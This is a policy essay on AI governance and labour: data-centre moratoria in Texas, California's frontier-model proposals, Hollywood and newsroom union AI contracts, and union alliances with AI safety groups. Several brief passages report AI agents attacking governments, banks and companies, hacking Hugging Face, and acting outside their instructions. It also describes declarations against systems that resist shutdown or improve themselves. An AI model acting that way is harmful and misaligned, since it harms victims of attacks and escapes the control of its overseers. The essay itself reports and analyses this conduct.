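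Companies will find it harder to move to another state if several states act together. Goldman Sachs estimated after the election that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned US capacity (Freedom Bunker, *Texas Governor-Elect Wants Data Center Pause; White House Says ‘Communities’ Should Decide*, 2026). The national moratorium that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez propose would leave American companies no other state to move to. They could still build abroad, although Trump threatened days after the election to penalise those that did. The bill has little chance of becoming law while Trump can veto it, even if Hawley persuades some Republicans to support a moratorium.

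Delaying a data centre does not change how laboratories test their models. A company whose new data centre opens six months late can still release a dangerous system without an independent audit. The delay would help only if governments or researchers used the time to develop better safeguards.

A moratorium could improve testing indirectly if legislators made safety rules a condition for lifting it, because companies that wanted to build would have a reason to accept the rules. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez moratorium could work this way if the regulations required to lift it covered frontier models. The conditions in Texas mostly concern electricity, water, taxes and residents' say over new sites, and a company could meet all of them without testing its models.

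### What has happened in Texas since the election

Texas resumed normal permit reviews in mid-November, two weeks after Abbott lost and several weeks before the audit was due. The first permit appears to have gone to SpaceX for a $24 billion project, according to Kern. Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* reports that the state then approved about 5 GW of new gas power for data centres within days, including a plant for an OpenAI campus. Cleanview, which tracks such projects, estimates regulators could approve another 4 to 8 GW before Hinojosa takes office on 19 January.

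Hinojosa plans to stop new approvals that day and wait for the legislature to pass protections in a session that ends on 31 May. She told Fox News that she does not have the power to stop data centres that already have permits. Her promise therefore gives developers a reason to apply early, which could weaken the moratorium before it begins. If she carries it out, Texas will have stopped issuing permits, resumed and stopped again within about four months, which is a good example of erratic policy but had little to do with jobs.

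Hinojosa wants laws that would make data-centre companies hire union labour and give up non-disclosure agreements, according to *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026). The laws would also require operators to protect local water supplies and pay for the electrical infrastructure they need, according to *Texas mantendrá congelados los nuevos centros de datos* (2026), from the Argentine news site Infobae. Unions disagree about data centres, but a guarantee of union work could make the projects more acceptable to some of them. Hinojosa told CNN that she does not hate data centres but objects to the way they take advantage of Texas.

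Hinojosa's power is limited because Republicans still control the state Senate and Abbott's appointees run the agencies that would have to carry out a pause. But some Republicans also want new rules. Senator Charles Perry filed a bill on 12 November that covers cooling, water reporting, the grid and tax breaks, and a majority of the Senate has signed on as authors, according to *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits* in Energy News Beat.

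The Daily Upside's *The Lone Star State of Data Centers After Historic Texas Midterms* reports that analysts at the bank Jefferies think such rules are more likely to raise costs than to substantially restrict the Texas projects. Rystad Energy expects the same nationally, because most of the winning candidates campaigned on making data centres pay for their use of the grid. From January, for example, Virginia will require new data-centre customers to commit to 14 years and provide collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt. Large technology companies can afford such terms more easily than small developers, so higher costs may do little to slow the leading AI laboratories.

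The White House has softened its tone. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, said there was still "plenty of room" for data centres to grow, and reportedly added that communities should decide whether to have them. In October, Trump had suggested that developers pay communities a "dividend". Such payments could reduce local opposition without helping displaced workers.

### California's proposals for frontier models

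On 18 November California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed AI safety measures, publishing recommendations from a panel of four experts. Under the recommendations, state officials could order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous system if its developer refused to act, and licensed independent auditors would test models, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

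The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The experts did not recommend imposing the limit immediately. Campaigners object in AI Special Session's *Newsom* that waiting for clear evidence of danger could leave the government too little time to act.

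Safety incidents did more to prompt these proposals than jobs or data centres did. Newsom convened the experts after AI agents attacked governments, banks and private companies, and he published their report in the same week that California's attorney general sued OpenAI over such attacks. But public anger about AI may have made the proposals more attractive to Newsom, who is likely to run for president and had previously been reluctant to support tough regulation.

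On 1 December, Newsom said he would issue an executive order the following week so that state agencies could prepare for laws he expected to pass within months. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports that one legislator, Josh Becker, has proposed a bill to control the pace of AI development, and another, Jerry McNerney, wants safety standards and mandatory evaluations. Laws passed in a special session could take effect immediately, but Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to call one. Becerra has promised to move quickly on standards, independent verification and shutdown powers.

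Becerra will also have to balance the budget. California relies heavily on income tax from people who have grown rich on AI shares, and the legislature's budget analyst has warned of severe shortfalls if the AI boom ends. This gives the new governor a financial reason to be cautious about slowing the companies he wants to regulate.

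## What unions have won and lost over generative AI

Between elections, unions can seek rules on AI by negotiating a contract with an employer, striking if the employer refuses, or lobbying legislators for a law. A contract can be very detailed, and the union can take an employer that breaks it to an independent arbitrator. But it binds only the employers that sign it, and it expires after a few years. A strike costs the employer money, so it works best when the strikers are hard to replace. A state law also protects workers without a union, but a governor can veto it and Congress can preempt it with a federal law. American unions have tried all three since 2023, and have won most of their detailed rules through contracts.

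### The Hollywood and video-game strikes

Film and television writers in the Writers Guild of America (WGA) went on strike on 2 May 2023 and reached a tentative agreement with the studios on 24 September. Akin Gump's *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA* calls generative AI one major factor in the dispute. A studio could have generated a rough script with a chatbot, then paid a writer less to fix it than an original screenplay would cost.

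The WGA contract stops studios from saving money by generating a first draft with AI and paying a writer only to rewrite it. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that software cannot be a writer, and that a script it produces does not count as an earlier draft when the studio works out pay and credit. Suppose a studio pays $100,000 for an original screenplay and $40,000 for a rewrite. Without this rule, it would save $60,000 by generating the first draft. With the rule, the writer who reworks the draft counts as its first writer, so the studio still pays $100,000.

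Under the contract, writers can use AI if the company agrees, but the company cannot require them to, and it must tell them when material it gives them is AI-generated. The contract does not stop studios from generating scripts with AI. It also leaves open whether AI companies can train models on writers' work, although the guild reserved the right to argue that they cannot.

Screen actors went on strike in July 2023. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, ratified a new contract on 5 December with 78.33% of the vote, according to DLA Piper (2023). Its main AI terms cover digital replicas, which are computer-generated copies of a performer's voice or likeness. SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101* says producers need the performer's consent to create or use one, and must give a "reasonably specific description" of how they intend to use it. If they use it in the production for which they made it, they generally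 pay the actor for the time she would have spent on set:

Pay for a replica = estimated days of work in person × (the actor's daily rate or the union minimum, whichever is higher)

An actor with a daily rate of $2,000 would receive $6,000 for replica scenes that would have taken her three days to film. She would also earn residuals, the payments performers receive when a film or programme is reused. But the producer owes nothing extra if her original fee would have covered those days.

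Consent protects some performers better than others. SAG-AFTRA told members in *A.I. Consent* (2024) that a producer can still refuse to hire someone who declines to be scanned. A star may be able to refuse and keep the role, but a little-known actor probably cannot. The contract was also much weaker on synthetic performers, which are entirely computer-generated and do not resemble any recognisable actor. Producers who wanted to use one only had to notify the union and bargain over it.

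Video-game performers went on strike on 26 July 2024, after more than 18 months of talks. SAG-AFTRA accused the employers of offering AI protections full of loopholes, and pointed out that other companies had accepted its terms during the strike. Members ratified an agreement in July 2025 with 95.04% of the vote, according to GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA union members approve end of strike with game firms over AI*.

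SAG-AFTRA's Interactive Media Agreement adapts the Hollywood terms to games, where software may generate dialogue while someone plays. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* explains that companies pay for a vocal replica by the line, with about ten generated words counted as one line. They must tell performers if a replica will talk in real time like a chatbot. For most uses, they cannot ask for consent to replicas in future games when they first hire a performer. Within 90 days of a game's release, they must report which characters used replicas and how they calculated the pay.

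Performers can also suspend their consent to the creation of new material with their digital replicas during a strike. This protects the strike, because a company that could keep generating an actor's voice would lose much less when she stopped working.

### The 2026 contracts

Writers and actors reached new agreements with the studios in 2026 without striking. Writers approved theirs with 90.38% of the vote, according to the Writers Guild of America East's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement with AMPTP* (2026). Actors approved theirs with more than 91%, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. The table compares the main AI terms with those in the 2023 agreements, using the guild's summary and the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

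| Subject | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated scripts | No effect on the writer's pay or credit | Unchanged |
| Licensing work to train commercial AI systems | No duty to notify the unions | Written notice, and discussion if the union asks |
| Replica that the producer did not create | Consent needed; pay open to negotiation | Consent, at least the minimum daily rate, and residuals |
| Replica used to dub an actor into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed if filming starts in July 2027 or later |
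| Replica used during a strike | No specific ban | Banned if the use needs consent and the actor could refuse to work |
| Synthetic performers | Notice and bargaining | Stricter notice and bargaining, and a test of "significant additional value" |

Under the test in the last row, producers state that they do not intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it adds significant value to the film. They must also show that a replica of a real actor, who would have to consent and be paid, could not do as well. If they break these commitments, an arbitrator can award damages greater than a human actor's pay.

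SAG-AFTRA had been expected to ask for more. The proposed "Tilly Tax", named after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood, would have made producers pay the union as much for a synthetic performer as for a human one. Studio sources told TheWrap (*SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*) that they would not accept the tax, because they had not yet begun to use such performers. The contract doesn't define "significant additional value". The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, argues that this uncertainty will deter producers, as will a process he expects to take about a month. That may be true while synthetic performers are a novelty, but an arbitrator could later accept a fairly weak justification.

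The terms on training are weaker still. The WGA can ask to discuss a licence, including any payment to writers, but a studio does not have to agree to pay. The actors' clause applies only if an unaffiliated company compensates the studio for material to train a publicly available commercial system. It would not cover a system that the studio trained for its own use. SAG-AFTRA had won more from advertisers in 2025, in a contract that bars them from using performers' data to train AI without consent, according to the union's announcement.

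Both Hollywood contracts last until mid-2030, a year longer than usual. This gives performers and writers stable terms, but AI companies will probably release several generations of models before the unions can renegotiate.

### Newsrooms and hospitals

Journalists at Politico have shown that a union can enforce an AI clause. Their 2024 contract requires 60 days' notice and good-faith bargaining before the company introduces an AI tool that would materially change their duties or could lead to layoffs. It also requires human oversight of AI used in newsgathering. Politico nevertheless published automated summaries of live events during the 2024 election campaign and offered subscribers a tool that wrote 500-word policy reports.

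An arbitrator found that both products broke the contract, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). Nobody had edited the products' output, which contained factual errors, and Politico had not given the union notice or a chance to bargain. After further negotiations, Politico agreed to shut down the report tool and not to revive the summaries, according to United Campus Workers of Georgia's *Journalists Shut Down AI Slop at POLITICO*.

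These accounts of the case come from the unions, but an agreement to withdraw two products is an unusually concrete result. The agreement came more than a year after the products appeared, too late to affect the events they had covered. The contract doesn't ban such tools, so Politico could introduce new ones if it gave notice, bargained and had people check the output.

Nurses in New York made AI one of many demands in a strike that began on 12 January 2026. About 15,000 nurses took part across three hospital systems, HealthDay reported. Their other demands included more staff, better protection from violence and secure health benefits. The hospitals called the demands as a whole too expensive, and one of them, Mount Sinai, arranged for 1,400 temporary nurses, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

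About 10,500 of the nurses ratified contracts on 11 February that included AI protections and raises of more than 12% over three years, according to Fortune (2026). The New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA) said its members had won AI safeguards in these contracts for the first time. Nurses at the third system, NewYork-Presbyterian, held out until later that month and also won limits on AI. Because so many issues were in dispute, the strike doesn't show how much the hospitals would have conceded on AI alone.

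### Laws on automated management

Most American workers have no union contract, so unions have also sought state laws. The AFL-CIO formed a task force for this purpose in summer 2025, after the Senate rejected a proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Lorena Gonzalez, who co-chairs the task force, said unions could not allow AI "to be our next NAFTA", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Labor unions mobilize to challenge advance of algorithms in workplaces*.

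In October 2025 the AFL-CIO launched its Workers First Initiative on AI, with principles for employers and legislators and a campaign to educate and mobilise members. In its announcement, the federation repeatedly called for "AI safety" but mostly discussed surveillance, production quotas set by algorithms, personal data and lost jobs. Gonzalez did describe unregulated AI as a threat to humanity as well as to workers. Even so, a politician who promises unions "AI safety" may mean something quite different from testing frontier models.

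California has been the main testing ground. In 2025 Jerry McNerney, the state senator who now wants mandatory evaluations of AI models, proposed a bill to stop employers from relying mainly on software to discipline or dismiss people. It would have required a human to review such decisions and banned tools that predict workers' behaviour, emotions or personality. Rob Atkinson, who runs a technology policy group, called the AFL-CIO's campaign "Luddite-inspired" and urged unions to seek better programmes for displaced workers instead. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that October, but in September 2026 he signed a law that bans employers from letting AI alone decide to fire people.

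Such a law stops a machine from dismissing people, but an employer can still replace them with one. If a bank's manager decides to close a department because a chatbot can do its work, a human has made the decision, so the law does not prevent it. Even for individual dismissals, the protection depends on how carefully the manager reviews the software's recommendation. A manager who approves hundreds of recommendations in an afternoon exercises little judgement.

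Unions have had less success with bills that would keep people in their jobs. The Teamsters, who represent many drivers, twice persuaded California's legislature to pass bills banning self-driving trucks without a human on board, but Newsom vetoed both. *How Major Labor Unions are Positioning on AI* (Mills Rodrigo, 2025) reports that Colorado's governor vetoed a similar bill in 2025. The Teamsters argue that driverless vehicles endanger the public as well as jobs. Newsom has seemed more willing to accept limits on automated management than on automation itself, perhaps because the former cost technology companies less.

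Workers strongly support human control over such decisions. The AFL-CIO surveyed more than 1,200 workers and published these results in April 2026, as Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026) reported:

| Survey result | Share of workers |
|---|---|
| A human should make decisions on hiring, firing and pay | 95% |
| Employers should tell workers if AI is monitoring them | 94% |
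| Employers should be transparent about AI | 92% |
| Their own employer has disclosed AI monitoring | 7% |

The federation's president, Liz Shuler, called the difference between what workers want and what employers disclose a "10-to-1 gap". However, some employers may have disclosed nothing because they do not use AI to monitor anyone, and only about half of the workers said their employer used AI at all. Like other polls on AI rules, the survey shows that the demands are popular but does not measure how much workers would give up for them.

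### Data centres divide the unions

Unions disagree most openly about building data centres. Unions of electricians and plumbers, whose members get work from the construction, have formed a partnership with OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone to oppose moratoria on building them, according to *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026). *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) reports that National Nurses United, the American Association of University Professors and the Association of Flight Attendants support the moratorium proposed by Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez.

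The AFL-CIO debated the issue at its convention in June 2026. Semafor's Eleanor Mueller afterwards asked Shuler whether she would support a moratorium, and Shuler answered "No." She wants data centres to use union labour, pay their fair share of costs, use water and electricity carefully, and have the community's support. She was also sceptical of proposals for the government to take stakes in AI companies, because she cares more about how companies use the technology.

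At the same convention, the president of National Nurses United accused billionaires of wanting to de-skill and replace workers. Delegates easily passed a resolution that called on politicians to choose between working people and "Big Tech's drive to maximize profits", according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections*. The wording suited both sides because it did not ask electricians to give up construction jobs.

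The federation needs positions that 65 unions can accept, which helps to explain why it concentrates on the use of AI at work. The building trades have nothing to lose from a rule against automated dismissal, but their members would lose work under a policy that slowed the construction of computing capacity. Unions that want a slowdown can campaign for one themselves, but they will have trouble making it the policy of the whole labour movement.

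### Unions that work with AI companies

Some unions also take money from AI companies. In 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, which has 1.8 million members, agreed to work with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic on free AI training for teachers. The companies promised $23 million over five years, including money for a training centre in New York. That is $4.6 million a year, or about $2.60 per member, so the union hardly depends on it to survive.

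Supporters can argue that teachers will encounter AI anyway and should learn about it from their own union. But the companies gain a respected partner and a chance to familiarise teachers with their products. The union may also hesitate to criticise companies that pay for one of its main programmes, although it has since called for a pause. Arria reports that union leaders who embrace AI face opposition from rank-and-file workers.

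The building trades' partnership with OpenAI seems more likely to affect AI safety governance, because its purpose is to defeat a particular policy. The unions already wanted data centres, and the partnership gives OpenAI's lobbying the support of organisations that voters may trust more than a technology company.

A union can work with an AI company without helping it grow. Mills Rodrigo notes that SAG-AFTRA reached a deal with OpenAI's video app Sora to crack down on videos that use actors' likenesses. This is closer to an ordinary negotiation, since the union wanted the company to restrict its product.

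### Beyond the workplace

Unions have won contract terms that require employers to get consent and pay for digital replicas of workers, give notice of new AI tools, and involve humans in some decisions. None of these terms limits how laboratories train or test frontier models, because unions bargain with their members' employers, such as film studios, hospitals and publishers. Laboratories that only sell AI to those employers are not parties to the contracts.

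Copyright gives unions a more direct way to influence training. In October 2026 the WGA and SAG-AFTRA filed arguments supporting The New York Times in its lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI over the use of its articles. If courts decide that AI companies need permission to train on such material, those companies will have to pay for it, remove it or find substitutes. Higher costs might slow some development, but a model trained only on licensed text could still help someone attack a computer network.

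The contracts also cover few of the workers most exposed to AI. Only a small minority of US private-sector workers belong to a union, and membership is especially uncommon among programmers, financial analysts and other office staff. Writers and actors have unusual bargaining power because they belong to established unions that can halt production across much of an industry. A customer-service worker at a company without a union has nobody to negotiate her terms, and if she and a few colleagues went on strike, they would probably be replaced.

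Young people looking for their first job are in an even weaker position, because unions mainly bargain for people who already have jobs. An employer that promises not to lay anyone off can still reduce its workforce by hiring fewer graduates. The Pacific dockworkers' agreement of 1960 likewise protected registered workers better than casual ones. California's new law cannot help first-time jobseekers either, though it may help employees contest an automated dismissal.

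## Alliances between unions and AI safety advocates

Union contracts do not bind AI laboratories, so unions that want limits on frontier AI have to ask legislators for them. Safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute have campaigned for such limits for years, mainly because they fear a catastrophe. Since 2024, some unions have backed the same bills as these groups, signed the same declaration and spoken at the same events. The unions and safety groups did not always have the same reasons, so it is unclear how long their cooperation would survive a dispute.

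### What each side brings and wants

Unions can mobilize large numbers of voters. The AFL-CIO had nearly 15 million workers in 63 unions when it launched its AI initiative in October 2025. Teachers and nurses live in almost every legislator's district, and their unions can ask them to phone, march or knock on doors. Unions also know how to get a bill through a state legislature. Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 947* (2026) names the California Federation of Labor Unions as the source of a bill on automated decisions by employers, which three Senate committees approved in April and May 2026 by votes of 3–1, 7–2 and 5–2.

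Safety groups have few members but know much more about frontier models than unions do. They can tell a legislator what an audit should test for and which models a law should cover. Some also have money. The Future of Life Institute has more than 35 staff and planned to spend up to $8 million on advertising in five states in 2026. Their case also appeals to people who care little about unions, because an AI catastrophe would harm everyone. A pastor or a conservative broadcaster may join a campaign to keep AI under human control, but is less likely to join one to protect actors' pay.

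The AI industry can outspend both unions and safety advocates. *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) reports that Leading the Future, a political committee funded by AI companies, spent millions to defeat Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had championed state regulation and was running for Congress. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), one of the unions most involved in the alliance, sponsors Janssen's newsletter.

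Unions mainly want their members to keep their jobs, pay and control over their work, and the AFL-CIO's initiative focuses on these goals. The AFT's May 2026 plan included a "Big Tech tax" and a ban on AI tools for elementary school pupils (Sparks, 2026, *Teachers’ Union’s AI Plan Seeks ‘Big Tech Tax,’ Elementary Screen Bans*). Safety groups want developers to show that a powerful model is safe before they train or release it. The aims of unions and safety groups overlap on independent oversight, companies' legal liability and states' freedom to pass their own laws. They diverge on ordinary automation, which most safety groups do not try to prevent.

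### SB 1047 and the fight over preemption

California's SB 1047 was the first major test of whether unions would support a law about frontier models. The 2024 bill would have required developers that spent more than $100 million on training a model to follow a written safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the model down. It would not have directly protected jobs, but it would have protected employees who reported dangers.

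Five labour organisations supported California's SB 1047: the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), SAG-AFTRA, the United Food and Commercial Workers, the Iron Workers and the California Federation of Labor Unions. SAG-AFTRA took no part in the debate while the bill was before the legislature, but wrote to Governor Newsom on 9 September 2024 to ask him to sign it. *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom* (2024) notes that many screen actors saw generative AI as an existential threat to their livelihoods. But artists, many of them union members, argued in a letter that the bill would protect everyone, not just artists.

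Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the frontier-model bill that SAG-AFTRA supported, on 29 September 2024. Earlier that month, at the union's headquarters, he had signed two bills on digital replicas that it also wanted. There is no sign that anyone traded one for the other, but a governor can evidently side with a union on its members' work while rejecting its position on frontier models. Union support also did not unite Democrats. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that California members of Congress Nancy Pelosi, Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren urged a veto, while Elon Musk and more than 100 current and former employees of AI-related companies supported the bill. Newsom signed a narrower law on frontier models a year later.

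In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, through a clause in a large tax and spending bill. Unions opposed the clause because it threatened state laws on automated management and driverless vehicles. Safety groups opposed it because they hoped states would pass laws like SB 1047 while Congress did nothing. On 1 July the Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1.

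The vote does not show how much the alliance contributed. Child-safety campaigners, Republican governors and attorneys general from both parties had also objected, and Marsha Blackburn, the Republican senator who proposed removing the clause, wanted to protect musicians and children. Opponents of preemption could also unite easily, because defending the states' right to legislate did not require them to agree on any particular law. The victory did not last long. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that December, and preemption was central to the White House framework of March 2026.

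### From the superintelligence statement to the Pro-Human Declaration

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and strong public support for doing so. No union was among the signatories the institute highlighted, who included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon, the former national security adviser Susan Rice and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt.

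Unions endorsed almost the same demand five months later. Representatives of labour, churches, and conservative and progressive groups had met safety advocates at several workshops and then in New Orleans, where they agreed on a text. The institute released it on 4 March as *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), with 33 principles under five themes.

| Theme | Principles | Example |
|---|---|---|
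| Keeping humans in charge | 7 | No superintelligence without scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| Avoiding concentration of power | 6 | Broad sharing of the wealth AI creates |
| Protecting the human experience | 7 | Testing of chatbots for harm to mental health before release |
| Human agency and liberty | 6 | No legal personhood for AI |
| Responsibility and accountability | 7 | Criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm |

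Three labour organisations signed: the AFT, SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute. The Tech Institute is part of the AFL-CIO, but its signature does not commit the federation's member unions. SEIU, the food workers and the Iron Workers had supported SB 1047, but they were not on the list of organisations in May 2026, and neither were the Teamsters or the United Auto Workers. AFT president Randi Weingarten and SAG-AFTRA's general counsel signed as individuals, as did Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck and David Autor, an economist who studied the political effects of Chinese imports.

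The text favours the safety groups' demands over those of labour, with the unions accepting specific limits on frontier AI in return for general language about employment. The text would forbid systems that can improve themselves autonomously or resist being shut down, and require independent review before anyone develops a highly autonomous system that may be hard to control. On employment, the preamble rejects a "race to replace" people in most jobs, and one principle says that decisions about AI's role in transforming work need democratic support. No principle requires notice of layoffs, gives workers a right to bargain over AI or promises to compensate those who lose their jobs.

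They may have thought this carried little risk, because a declaration isn't binding. The institute's announcement, Hardin's *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026), emphasized jobs. In it the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, accused AI companies of being "poised to wreak havoc on the economy by eliminating jobs". Max Tegmark, its chair, told reporters that companies wanted to build a superintelligence that could by definition replace every human job. This argument gives a union a reason to oppose superintelligence even if its leaders doubt that the technology would kill anyone.

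### The April event and the Pro-Human Assembly

Union leaders did not yet sound like safety advocates in public. In April 2026 Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO, Shawn Fain of the UAW and Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers joined Bernie Sanders at a press conference in Washington. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* quotes Shuler as calling a race to advance AI "with no guardrails or protections for people" reckless and dangerous. Fain, who has pressed for a 32-hour week, said workers had to get their fair share. Weingarten wanted a human being in charge of society, "not a robot and not a chatbot".

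They signed no joint text there. Sanders wanted them to help him press Congress for a data-centre moratorium, but Shuler told an interviewer two months later that she would not support one. Futurism described Sanders's demand as a pause on AI development until safety nets were in place for displaced workers. That would be a different policy with a different purpose, because those safety nets could be ready long before anyone knew how to control a superintelligence.

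Groups of OpenAI's agents hacked the startup Hugging Face in July, and by September other companies had reported agents acting outside their instructions. *AI industry leaders call for development to slow down* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports that on 12 September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for a global slowdown in AI development, and that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google's AI work agreed with him online.

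The Future of Life Institute organised the Pro-Human Assembly three days later, and nearly 300 people filled a Washington ballroom, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). Sanders spoke of AI escaping human control and announced a bill with Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence. World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026), a hostile account, reports that Shuler and Weingarten also took part and attacks both for appearing with Bannon.

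The speakers agreed that stronger safeguards were needed but disagreed on which ones. Sanders wanted a treaty with China to pause advanced AI, whereas Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the American AI industry from China before turning to rules at home (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). The assembly gave the campaign publicity and Sanders an audience for his bill, but it produced no common legislative programme.

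Unions also had their own reasons to worry about the industry. On the day of the assembly, the AFT (2026) asked the Treasury Secretary to investigate whether the AI companies' debts endangered its members' retirement savings. Such an investigation could slow frontier development if it made it harder for AI companies to borrow, but its purpose would be to protect pensions.

### Weingarten's call for a pause

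Five days after the assembly, Weingarten published a column that the union titled *AI safety must be the priority* (2026). VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’* quotes her saying that warnings of rogue agents wiping out humanity "are no longer the stuff of science fiction".

On 1 December, Weingarten (2026) went further in *We Must Keep Humans in Control*. She called for an immediate pause on building and releasing any frontier model that might cause a catastrophe or threaten humanity's survival. The pause would last until there were "meaningful, enforceable" safeguards that someone independent had checked. She also called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, which she defined as AI systems independently modifying and improving their own capabilities in ways that could accelerate beyond meaningful human control.

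The pause was new for the AFT, but the ban was not, because the union had already endorsed the declaration's principle against autonomous self-improvement. The declaration would prohibit superintelligence, which may not exist yet, while Weingarten's pause could apply to models that companies are already developing or selling. She did not specify who would decide that a system poses a potentially catastrophic risk, or by what test, and the number of models affected depends on both. The pause might affect almost no models if the companies decided, but it could halt most frontier work if an independent regulator could stop any model until its developer proved it safe.

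Weingarten's main concern was loss of control. She wrote that AI was outpacing people's ability to "understand, control or govern it", cited warnings from people inside the companies and said that no company should decide alone how much risk humanity must accept. Workers were a smaller part of her argument. She said that the race was proceeding with too little regard for their economic security and that they should not bear the cost of technological change. The pause would end when safeguards were in place, regardless of how many jobs AI was replacing by then.

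The timing also suggests that safety incidents, rather than job losses, were the cause. In April and May she had talked about classroom screens, taxes on technology companies and AI replacing human beings. Her warnings about rogue agents came after the summer's attacks. Concern about jobs may have made her members more receptive, but it does not easily explain why she asked for a ban on self-improving systems instead of protection against layoffs.

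Weingarten's demand for a pause should not be taken as a vote by the union. She worded it as "I am calling" and cited no decision by the AFT's executive council or convention, although elsewhere she wrote of what "our union" had done. The convention normally meets in the summer of even-numbered years, so delegates may not vote on the demand until 2028, though the executive council could take it up sooner. She will find it harder to commit the union's campaign money and endorsements to a pause if members have not agreed to it.

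Weingarten also did not have to break with the companies that fund the union's AI academy. The heads of two funders, Anthropic and OpenAI, had already spoken in favour of slowing down, and she said her call did not mean walking away from companies willing to accept binding safeguards. But she asked for more than the companies had offered, rejecting voluntary assurances and calling for enforceable public standards.

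### Agreeing on a law for different reasons

Groups often support the same law for different reasons. In 1995, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people settle on a decision without resolving their deeper disagreements. A teacher who fears for her job and a researcher who fears human extinction can both support independent audits of AI companies, provided they agree on what the auditors will do.

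In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle described a more cynical kind of alliance, which he called "bootleggers and Baptists". In parts of the American South, Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds, while bootleggers profited by selling illegally when the shops were closed. Both groups wanted the bans, and the Baptists supplied a respectable argument for them. In 2023, Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who opposed SB 1047, applied the comparison to AI companies that he suspected of wanting regulation to keep out competitors.

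A critic could call this a "bootleggers and Baptists" coalition, with unions as the bootleggers and safety groups supplying the moral case for rules that protect union jobs. The comparison fits poorly so far, because neither SB 1047 nor the declaration would have done much to protect jobs. It could fit better if unions used safety claims to block a technology that threatened jobs but not safety. The Teamsters' campaign to require a human in every driverless truck is a borderline case, because the requirement would certainly protect jobs and might also prevent accidents.

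Both theories suggest that such a coalition is strongest while its proposals are general. "Independent oversight" can mean testing for biological weapons or inspecting how a warehouse sets quotas. Once legislators have to write the clause, fund inspectors and allow exemptions, each partner finds out how much the other cares about its part. These coalitions also find it easier to block a law than to write one, as the Senate vote on preemption illustrates.

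### Three cases that would divide the partners

A customer-service model could pass every safety test and still divide unions from safety groups. It might obey its operators, make fewer mistakes than the 500 people it replaces, and be unable to help anyone make a weapon. Most safety groups would have no reason to stop it, and some would welcome it as evidence that careful development works. The workers' union would want to delay it or make the employer bargain over it. Safety groups could avoid a quarrel by supporting notice periods and compensation, which would require little of them. But a union that had helped them get safety tests adopted might expect them to oppose the model itself, and they could not do so without abandoning their claim that they object only to dangerous systems.

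Suppose a laboratory trains a model to design viruses and uses it only for its own research. No employer buys it and nobody loses a job, but an error or a theft could start a pandemic. Safety groups would treat this as an emergency. A union could easily support them by signing a letter, and Weingarten's pause would cover such a model whether or not it replaced anyone. Unions of health workers would have a further reason to help, since their members would have to treat the victims. But a union can ask a legislator for only so many favours, and its leaders would have to explain to members facing layoffs why they had used one on a laboratory that employed none of them.

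The third case is a bargain. Congress offers strong protection against AI layoffs on condition that federal law overrides state AI laws. A union will stay with its partners' alternative bill if

chance that the joint bill passes × its value to the union ≥ chance that the offer passes × its value to the union

The invented numbers below illustrate how the wording of the offer could determine the outcome. Each partner scores a proposal relative to the status quo, which is set at zero.

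| Proposal | Chance of passing | Value to union | Expected value to union | Value to safety group | Expected value to safety group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint bill: frontier audits and notice of layoffs | 30% | 6 | 1.8 | 8 | 2.4 |
| Job protection; overrides all state AI laws | 50% | 8 − 5 = 3 | 1.5 | −7 | −3.5 |
| Job protection; overrides only state laws on frontier models | 50% | 8 − 1 = 7 | 3.5 | −7 | −3.5 |

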